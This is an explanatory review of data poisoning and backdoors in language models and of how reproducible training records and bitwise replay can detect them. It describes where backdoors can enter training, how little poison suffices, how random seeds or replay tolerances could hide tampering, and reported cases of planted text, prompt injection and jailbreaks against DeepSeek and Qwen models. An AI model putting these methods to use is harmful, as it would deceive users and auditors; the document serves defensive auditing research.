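# Reproducible training pipelines and the detection of data poisoning and backdoors in AI models

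## What a backdoor is and what a reproducible training pipeline records

A backdoor in an AI model is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition someone chose in advance, called the trigger. The best-studied way to insert a backdoor is data poisoning, which means placing examples in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless example, a language model that writes in English until a particular string appears in the prompt, then continues in German. The string is the trigger, the switch to German is the backdoor, and the poison is the set of training documents that taught the model to link the two. The model stayed in English when the researchers tried a similar-looking string.

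Data poisoning and backdoors can occur separately. Someone who fills the training data with praise for one brand of printer poisons the data without creating a backdoor, because the model's answers shift for every user and no trigger is involved. Someone with access to the developer's systems can add a backdoor by altering the training code or the finished model directly, without poisoning any data.

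Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally for testers who do not know the trigger. Inspecting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine its output, is not much easier. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that poisoning leaves nothing in the weights like an altered line of code that a security tool could flag. Hatta (2026) concludes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the only audit available for a trillion-parameter model is procedural, which means checking that the claimed inputs really produce the claimed output. That conclusion may be too strong, because auditors can also probe a finished model or look for traces in its weights. But it explains the interest in requiring developers to keep records that let others inspect and repeat the training.

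### From web pages to a released model

The training pipeline is everything that produces a model's weights, from the first download of data to the hardware that does the arithmetic. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full pipeline for a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute.

Ai2 first gathered crawled web text, academic PDFs and other sources. It then removed duplicates and low-quality text, which left a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool. The mix repeats some of the better documents, so a list of the files in the pool is not enough to establish what the model was trained on.

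Pretraining teaches the model to predict each next token in the mix, one small batch at a time. After every batch, the training code adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Ai2 then ran two shorter stages of the same kind, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and one on long documents. Fine-tuning turns the resulting base model into one people can use. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trains on problems whose solutions a program can check. The developer then releases the model by publishing its weights or putting it behind an online service.

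The training run for the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days and was messier than this outline. Pretraining began on 512 graphics processors (GPUs) and moved to 1,024 after nine and a half days, with crashes and restarts during the run. The team ran the 100-billion-token stage twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights. It also repeated the fine-tuning stages with different settings before choosing a result. An accurate record of the run has to include details such as the merge and the change in hardware.

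Outsiders can reach the early part of such a pipeline without breaking into anything. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier estimate that well-timed edits could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the periodic snapshots that developers download. They calculate that this would let an attacker poison up to 0.27% of the training data for Ai2's first OLMo models. In at least one reported case outside the laboratory, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories in 2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it how to get around its own safety rules.

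### What a complete record holds

Hatta lists seven things that jointly determine a trained model's behaviour, the last of them being the weights themselves. Adapted to a pipeline with several stages, a complete training record would hold roughly the following:

- The data, in the order in which the model read it, together with the raw sources and the filtering code that turned one into the other.
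- The training code for every stage, including the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens and any code that changes the weights after pretraining.
- The settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size.
- The random seeds, which are the starting numbers for every shuffle and random draw. Seeds alone may not be enough, because the numbers a run actually draws can also depend on how the system schedules work across machines.
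- The versions of all software, down to compilers and the libraries that run on the GPUs.
- The hardware: the GPU model, its driver and the way the machines connect to each other.
- Checkpoints and logs from along the way.

During reinforcement learning, the model practises on checkable problems and learns from the answers it has just generated, so the run produces part of its own training data. The record has to include those answers and their scores, or allow somebody to regenerate them exactly.

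Existing standards cover much of this list, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to document some of it. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, requires fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning code in its training-code component but only recommends publishing the log files. The logs deserve more weight in a search for backdoors, because they show restarts and sudden changes that the code alone would not.

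A checkpoint is a saved copy of the full training state at one step. Besides the weights, a faithful restart needs the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight (the optimizer state), the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. For the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 with code, checkpoints and optimizer states. They restarted training of the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point, after 71,000 batches, with poison mixed in, so they did not have to repeat the first half. An auditor can also restart from one checkpoint, run training forward to the next and compare the result with the saved checkpoint.

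Hash commitments address a different weakness, that a developer could quietly rewrite the record afterwards. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the dataset produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as the first. A developer who publishes the fingerprint before training commits to the file without revealing it. An auditor who later receives the data can recompute the fingerprint to see whether anything has changed. Fingerprints also save space. Zhang and colleagues considered publishing them in place of their bulky poisoned datasets, since anyone who runs their code can generate an identical copy and check it. A commitment fixes the content and date of a declaration, but it doesn't show that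 the developer trained on that file or that the file is free of poisoned data.

### Four degrees of disclosure

Few developers publish anything close to the full list. Most people use a model by sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back, which is how Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models reach the public. With only this access, an outsider is limited to a black-box audit, which means sending inputs and reading outputs, and cannot independently check whether today's model is the same as last week's.

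Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* cites a recent example, Inkling, which the American startup Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. In a weights-only audit, auditors can examine the weights themselves but learn nothing certain about where they came from. Versions of the model from earlier stages of training may not be available either. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has no public base model, so outsiders can study only the end of the pipeline.

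A smaller group of developers publishes the data and the recipe as well. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on an earlier generation of its models, calls this the fully open approach and counts Pythia as an example. Ettinger and colleagues add Marin, from Stanford, and the Swiss model Apertus. *OLMo* (2024) describes Ai2's first release, which includes the whole pretraining corpus, the code, more than 500 checkpoints and a tool that shows which data the model was trained on at each step. The tool is especially useful in a search for poison, because an investigator who sees odd behaviour appear between two checkpoints can go straight to the text used between them. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents the newest suite of this kind, a deliberately small one of five models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints from which others can resume training.

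A model can be called "open" while providing less than this. Hatta recounts how the Open Source Initiative settled in October 2024 on a definition that accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself, as long as a skilled person could use it to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition makes this compromise because developers often have no legal right to redistribute their training data. But it is too weak for detecting poison, because a substantially equivalent dataset could lack a few hundred poisoned documents without anyone noticing.

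Hatta observes that a release in the most demanding class of *The Model Openness Framework*, with all 17 components public, does not guarantee that a second training run will yield identical weights. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly, and the difference grows over the run. A bitwise reproducible run, which the OPEN-1B project attempts, gives exactly the same bits on different hardware. An auditor replaying such a run can treat any mismatch as a reason to investigate, without having to decide how much difference is noise and how much could hide a deliberate change.

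### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data they required, which made large models look fairly safe. If poison has to make up 0.1% of the data, an attacker needs a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion tokens of training data. Souly and colleagues tested whether the share is the right measure. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds,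 for 72 models in all.

The backdoor in these runs was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. According to Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish as the target behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant the text was visibly damaged.

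With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller. In the Pythia runs, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When the team poisoned the fine-tuning data of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

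So few poisoned documents are hard to find by sampling a data record. If the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of the 250 poisoned ones.

It is less clear how widely the result applies. Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size, but the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also among the easiest behaviours to implant. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safety rules on cue, and nobody knows whether a near-constant number of documents would be enough for those behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive fine-tuning. In the Pythia runs, continued training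 on clean data gradually weakened the German backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning, and the gibberish attack did so at 0.001%. The fourth, meant to switch off safety training, failed because the models had never properly learned it, so its failure is not evidence that fine-tuning removes poison. More recently, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor from pretraining data alone could survive clean fine-tuning into a small agent, a model that takes actions on a computer, and that the surviving backdoor was stronger at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found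 the opposite effect of size for poison that nudged a preference and had no trigger. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after fine-tuning, and the largest ones kept less than 15%. So developers cannot count on later training to remove poison, but how the risk changes with scale seems to depend on the kind of poison.

### The precedent in software

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. People write software as readable source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that computers run. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a doctored compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program and inserts the same trick into every new copy of the compiler, so the source code of both programs looks clean. Reproducible builds, which Debian and other Linux projects have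 pursued for years, are a partial solution. Hatta describes how independent parties compile the same source with the same tools and must get identical files, so they can detect a compromised build server by its different output. This works against Thompson's trick only if somebody starts from an untainted compiler. The xz case of 2024 showed another limit of the method. A contributor to xz, a compression tool widely used on Linux, earned the maintainer's trust over about two years and then put a backdoor into the released source packages, hiding the hostile code in files disguised as test data. Anyone who faithfully compiled those packages got the backdoor too. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because his logins were taking half a second too long.

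Both failures have a counterpart in the training of AI models, and they call for different checks. Replay checks whether the record is true, meaning that the weights came from the declared data and code, without any data, code or weight edits that the record omits. It does not check whether the contents of the record are clean. If the 250 documents are in the recorded data, they are declared poison, and an honest replay will reproduce the backdoor, so somebody still has to search the data for them.

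## Which ways of inserting a backdoor a replay would expose

In a perfect replay of a training run, an auditor has the complete training record, repeats every step on hardware that reproduces the arithmetic bit for bit, and compares the final weights with the ones the developer released. Real audits of large models will fall short of this, but the ideal case sets an upper limit on what replay can find.

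If a replay produces different weights from the released ones, the record is wrong or leaves out something that shaped the model. A match means that the recorded inputs are enough to produce the released weights, so anything missing from the record made no difference to them. But a match is no evidence that the inputs are safe, because a poisoned input that is in the record has the same effect in both runs.

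An early proposal for such a check, Berghoff's *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), suggested that developers seal the training record in a hash tree, which condenses many fingerprints into one, and sign the result. The record covers the network's architecture, the training function with its settings and seeds, a fingerprint of each piece of data, the order in which the run used the data, and the starting weights. A verifier checks the signature, checks that the record and the data match their fingerprints, and then repeats the training. Repeating the training is by far the most demanding step, but it exposes a developer who lied about any item that affected the outcome. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warned that his method "only guarantees that the data provided were actually used for training". He considered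 the techniques then available for finding poison too unreliable to depend on.

The table applies the same reasoning to nine places where a backdoor could enter.

| Where the backdoor enters | Who could put it there | Result of a perfect replay | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Anyone who can publish or edit pages that a crawler collects | Match | Search the recorded data for poison |
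| Contractor or preference data | Annotators, data suppliers, employees, users who rate answers | Match | Search this data and trace who supplied each item |
| Data the trainer adds in secret | The developer, an employee or an intruder | Mismatch if the record omits the data, match if it includes them | Locate the first step that differs, or search the data |
| Direct weight edits | Anyone who can overwrite the weights, including a site that hosts them | Mismatch, unless the record includes the edit | Examine any declared edits and check which weights users actually receive |
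| Training code | Employees, intruders, contributors to shared code | Match if the recorded code contains the backdoor, otherwise mismatch | Review the code, including the code that filters data |
| Model architecture | Whoever designs the model or publishes the code that defines it | Match if the recorded design contains the backdoor, otherwise mismatch | Compare the design with a standard one and explain every difference |
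| Data order and random seeds | Whoever chooses them | Match | Have someone else supply the randomness, or demand proof of a fair draw |
| Compilers and libraries | Maintainers, or an intruder at a site that distributes software | Match with the same tools, possibly a mismatch with clean ones | Rebuild the tools from source or use independent ones |
| An upstream model that supplied starting weights or synthetic data | The upstream developer, or anyone who attacked that developer | Match | Audit the upstream model and its own training record |

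Some rows allow both outcomes because an attacker may be able to choose whether a change enters the record. For example, an employee may want the model to train on poisoned documents. If he slips them into the run while the record lists only the clean dataset, the replay departs from the original at the first affected step. If he adds them to the dataset before the developer fingerprints it, they become declared poison and the replay matches. To avoid a mismatch, he has to leave the documents where an auditor can read them. This is replay's main contribution to the search for poison, and its value depends on the data audit that follows.

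What a replay exposes also depends on how far back the record goes. Documents that the employee inserted after filtering look like any others if the record begins with the finished training set. If it begins with the raw downloads and the filtering code, an auditor can rerun the filter and see that its output lacks those documents. Berghoff makes the related suggestion of extending the sealing to the collection and preparation of data. A longer record does not help with poisoned text that was already on a web page when the developer downloaded it.

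### Poison from the public web and from contractors

An outsider can poison public web data without access to the developer's systems. The developer downloads the text, records it honestly and trains on it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the attacker has little control over whether this happens, because the developer may filter out the text or not select it for training.

Direct evidence shows that hostile text gets through the first stage. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the research group DFRLab reports an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as raw material. The archive contained material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda, almost certainly to influence language models. This is attempted data poisoning, but it has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. The material's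 presence in the archive also does not show how much of it any particular model learned.

The best-known claim of a successful attack concerns DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny the Liberator backdoored the model through text in public code repositories. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (February 2025), so the claim that the attack worked comes from the person who says he carried it out. Banerjee and Aarne also place the episode in 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year, so any text that influenced its training must have been online before then.

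In a similar case from the same period, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Pliny reported having planted instructions online months earlier, which the model fetched with its search tool. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions it reads while answering. The planted text doesn't have to enter the training data, and the weights don't change. To a user the result can look the same as poisoning, so a test of the R1 claim would have to start by switching off web search.

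Even without search, a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules) may work on a model because its safety training is weak. In *Security Stress Test*, researchers at FAR.AI found that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They concluded that any updates to the safeguards had failed to block it. Pliny's prompts could have worked on R1 for the same reason, whether or not they were in its training data.

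A convincing test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the repository text and one without, and compare their responses. Outsiders can't do this because DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data. The claim is plausible, given how few documents Souly and colleagues needed in their experiments, but the evidence is too thin to establish that a released model was poisoned.

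Fine-tuning data and preference data usually come from employees or paid suppliers, so Banerjee and Aarne expect an attacker to need inside access in most cases. An insider can study the company's filters and write poison that gets past them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet this data less thoroughly than web text. Ordinary users may also be able to poison the data if the developer trains on their ratings and enough of them reward bad answers. A replay would reproduce the effects of this poison without exposing it. A record of who supplied each item still helps, because an auditor who finds one poisoned example can check everything else from that supplier.

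### Changes to weights, code and architecture

Replay is most useful against an attacker who alters the finished weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider such edits a low priority because they leave clear traces. Setting weights to zero is easy to spot, and adding random noise makes the model suddenly worse than its saved checkpoints. But these crude edits damage the model, and a careful attacker would try to preserve its normal performance. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. An auditor with a perfect replay doesn't need to know what a suspicious edit looks like, because any difference from the replayed weights is enough to expose one.

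Developers also edit weights for good reasons, as Ai2 did when it merged two sets of weights for Olmo 3. A replay repeats any recorded merge. But if one of the two sets had come from outside without its own record, it could have carried a backdoor into the merged model, and the replay would still have matched.

A replay checks a file of weights, but most people use models through a developer's servers. The developer could pass the audit with one set of weights and serve another. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular checks that the model in service has the same fingerprint as the approved one, ideally through a channel built into the hardware. They also mention the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation. A malicious prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger, and a replay of the training would not check the prompt.

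If malicious training code is part of the recorded code, the replay will match, because the auditor runs the same code. The same is true of a model architecture with a hidden component that responds to a trigger. Detecting either requires a code review, which is more manageable than reading trillions of tokens, although the xz case showed that experienced programmers can miss a backdoor in code that is open to inspection. The review has to include the data filters, because an attacker can weaken a filter to let through poisoned web data that the developer would have removed, while leaving nothing hostile in the training code itself.

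### Software and models from other suppliers

In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues compare producing an open model with producing open-source software. An attacker can tamper with the source material, the dependencies (the outside components a project relies on), the training process or the site that distributes the result. The researchers note that poisoned training data has been studied extensively, and they show real and potential attacks across this wider range of targets.

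A replay can miss a backdoor hidden in a compiler or library. An auditor needs the developer's exact software versions to get the same bits, but installing the developer's copies also installs any backdoor they contain, so the replay matches. If an intruder tampered only with the compiled copies, the auditor could expose the tampering by compiling the same source code with a trusted compiler and running the training again. If the malicious code is in the source, rebuilding will reproduce it. The auditor could switch to a different library that does the same job, but it will probably round some numbers differently, so the bit-for-bit comparison would no longer work.

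Many developers start from someone else's weights and train them further. A backdoor in the starting weights carries over into both the original run and the replay, so the two can match even when the developer has a complete record of its own training. To replay the earlier training, the auditor needs the upstream developer's record, which may exist for a fully open model such as Olmo 3 but doesn't for most open-weight models.

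Synthetic data, which another model has written, carries a similar risk. The auditor can replay the training on the recorded text, and even have the same upstream model regenerate it, without learning whether that model is trustworthy. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each sample. Reading the samples may not be enough, since in the experiments in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, text passed preferences between different families of models even after the researchers had removed every mention of the subject.

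### The undetectability theorem

In most of these cases, an auditor who gets a match can still look for the backdoor, because it is in data, code or a model that somebody could in principle examine. Random numbers, which a run uses to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, among other things, are harder to check because they look meaningless even when the developer chose them honestly. Sealing them in the record prevents later changes but doesn't show how the developer chose them.

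Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can matter. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it turn any refusal into an approval by making a small change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The backdoor has no single trigger phrase that the bank could find by chance.

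The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the classifier from one that the company trained honestly. More exactly, let h be an honestly trained classifier and h′ a backdoored one, and let D be any test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time doesn't explode as the model grows. The test outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Undetectability requires that the difference

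|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]|

be negligible for every such test. In other words, the test raises the alarm almost equally often for both classifiers. The definition leaves open whether someone with unlimited computing time could find the backdoor.

The first of Goldwasser and colleagues' two main results covers the black-box setting, where a test can only send inputs and read outputs. They prove that in this setting an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography does. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The backdoor is not designed to be hidden from someone who can read the model's internals, however, and inserting it involves changing the classifier, so a replay would expose it unless the record included the change.

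In the white-box setting, the test has access to the complete model, and the theorem covers networks trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that fills a single hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the layer after it. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on such problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A similar result covers another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

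In the white-box result, the dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The guarantee holds even if the trainer hands over the training data and those random numbers along with the model. An auditor could therefore use them to reproduce the model exactly, find nothing wrong with the data or the algorithm, and still have a backdoored model, so it matters who chose the random numbers.

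Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to prevent tampering with the random numbers. The client can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Recording a seed and a standard generator also leaves less room for tampering than recording the raw numbers, although a trainer could try many seeds and keep a favourable one unless somebody else helps choose the seed before the run. These remedies suit a client who already knows which algorithm and data to use, but a client who hires the trainer for its expertise has to trust many more of its choices.

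### How far the theorem reaches

The white-box theorem doesn't apply to today's language models. It covers networks whose random layer stays fixed during training, whereas training a language model updates its starting weights many thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training.

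Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the lattice-based backdoor from the 2022 result, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives its owner no real advantage over other attackers.

Their own construction gives its owner a large advantage and works in deep networks, again by changing only how the trainer generates the randomness of the first layer. It is also undetectable in a stronger sense, because even a test with unlimited computing time would do only slightly better than guessing. The first layer must compress its input with random numbers that training leaves unchanged, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The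 backdoor's owner can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, which might let a harmful file pass for a harmless one. This is still quite different from making a language model switch behaviour when it reads a trigger.

Other backdoor constructions apply to more familiar models. One by Bogdanov and colleagues (2024) covers some language models, but it relies on a form of code scrambling far too slow for practical use, and even models without the backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) obtained a guarantee of undetectability for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by altering their finished weights. An audit of the weights alone would have great difficulty finding such a backdoor, but a perfect replay would easily expose it if the alteration was missing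 from the record.

### Whether poisoned data can hide a backdoor equally well

An attacker who can only poison data seems to be in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model can learn the secret rule for recognising triggers only from the labels on training examples, that is, from which inputs the attacker pairs with the bad behaviour. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

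Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger depended on whether the number at one secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacked models memorised most of their training examples, but both they and the defender's models did no better than chance on new ones.

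The result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and finding them is often the hardest part. A training record contains the attacker's own examples, but nothing marks them as poison. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. It supplied good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight strings, and began to fail at nine. The theorem covers recovering the rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attacks that tailor the training inputs to a secret key. Within those limits, the result is encouraging for data audits, because cryptography gives this kind of poison no extra protection once somebody has found enough of it.

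### Defences that don't need to find the backdoor

A defender who cannot detect a backdoor can still try to disable it. One way is to train the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it behaves identically and standard training steps leave its weights unchanged. They also analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. This cancels small manipulations if the defender knows roughly how large they are, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger ones.

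Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. One of their examples is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out u. By repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer, the user can make an error very unlikely, even if the program always adds x and y incorrectly when given them directly.

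The same idea can provably neutralise backdoors in a model, and a user only needs to send inputs and read outputs. It works when the correct answers follow a mathematical pattern, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function, that lets the user compute the answer to one question from the answers to several random ones. The researchers regard their results as preliminary evidence that methods like this could one day protect real systems. Nobody has yet identified such a pattern for open-ended requests to a language model.

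## Making a training run repeatable bit for bit

A perfect replay needs the auditor's hardware to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, which ordinary training software doesn't ensure. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained an image classifier and a small language model on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version and random seed and turning on the settings meant to make runs deterministic. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights, but runs on different types diverged as training went on. Such models can have similar overall accuracy but give very different answers to particular inputs.

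An auditor with the same type of GPU can avoid most of this with a moderate slowdown, which *ReplayAudit* (2026) puts at 13% to 50% more time per step for a 7-billion-parameter model. But an outside auditor may not be able to get the developer's chips, and a group of independent auditors is unlikely to own identical ones.

### Why chips disagree

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The largest number in FP16, a common 16-bit format, is 65,504, and its neighbours near that end of the scale are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add the same three numbers in two different orders:

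(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. FP16 cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

Sums like this occur throughout training, including in every matrix multiplication. A GPU is fast because it splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines their partial results. How it splits the work depends on the number of cores and the size of the memory caches, so different chips add in different orders. Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's matrix multiplication units also add differently from one generation to the next. When an Ampere unit adds 16 products to a running total, it adds the first eight and then the other eight. A unit from the newer Hopper generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit of precision. Order can vary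 even on a single chip if the software lets each thread add its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company's report on its own models, names this as a frequent cause of runs that don't repeat.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several other ways in which the same instruction can give different results:

- To compute a × b + c, a chip can round once at the end or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The compiler chooses, and compilers for different chips choose differently.
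- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
- To divide by a whole number, a processor really divides, but an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by the rounded reciprocal. The two results can differ in the last digit.
- The same seed produces one sequence of random numbers on a processor, another on an NVIDIA GPU and a third on an Apple GPU. On an NVIDIA GPU the sequence can also depend on how the software divides the work.

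Training on many GPUs adds more sources of variation. With an ordinary data loader, the order of the training text changes with the number of GPUs. The order in which software adds up results from the GPUs also depends on the network connecting them. When Donaghy and colleagues imitated one of these sums on a single machine, their result matched the cluster's to about one part in 100 billion, but not bit for bit.

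A difference in the last digit of one number is harmless by itself, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences compound over the rest of the run.

### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier can accept a replay if its weights are close enough to the original, but the tolerance must be wide enough for honest runs on different hardware to pass. Any smaller change to the weights will pass too. Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use this margin to make small but harmful changes. Nobody has shown that the usual tolerances hold up against someone trying to exploit them.

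This is a practical worry with backdoors because they take so little poison. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged about 1,700 tokens. In a training step of 4.7 million tokens, one such document makes up less than 0.04% of the data, and an attacker could spread 250 of them over 250 steps. Whether rounding noise would hide the effect of each one depends on the model and the tolerance. Restarting from every saved checkpoint stops rounding differences from accumulating and lets the auditor set a narrower tolerance, but an attacker who stays within it still goes undetected. Srivastava and colleagues point out that other researchers have already forged records for proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme that accepts small differences between weights.

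If honest replays match in every bit, no tolerance is needed. The two main ways to achieve this are for the trainer to record enough about its rounding for other hardware to reproduce it, or for everyone to agree on a single order for all arithmetic.

### Recording the trainer's rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues have in mind a client who pays a company to train a model and later becomes suspicious of the result. An auditor repeats the training on a different type of GPU, using a log of rounding decisions that the trainer kept during the original run. The method works as follows:

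1. The trainer calculates in a higher precision than the finished model needs, for example 64 bits for a 32-bit model, and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs mostly affect the last digits, which the rounding removes.
2. Now and then an output falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, so one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down. To deal with these cases, the trainer logs the direction in which it rounded.
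3. If an output is very close to a 32-bit number, the trainer logs "ignore" instead. Another GPU will round to the same number but may approach it from the other side, so copying the direction would lead to the wrong result.
4. The auditor repeats the training and changes its own rounding wherever the log shows that the trainer went the other way.

An example with 32-bit arithmetic and 16-bit results shows why the log is necessary. The exact sum of 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 is less than a millionth above the midpoint between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers. Adding the three numbers in that order and then rounding gives 23.390625, but swapping the last two gives 23.375. The extra precision of 32-bit arithmetic doesn't prevent this, because a tiny error is enough to push the sum across the midpoint.

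Both sides also take a fingerprint of the weights at regular intervals and combine the fingerprints pair by pair in a hash tree, the structure that Berghoff proposed for sealing a training record. If the auditor's top fingerprint equals the trainer's, every checkpoint matched. If not, the two sides compare the fingerprints one level down, follow the earliest branch that differs, and repeat. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need ten rounds to find the first one that differs. A judge can then catch a cheating trainer or an auditor who raises a false alarm by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

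The method produced identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types in both tests. The first test trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from scratch, and the second fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

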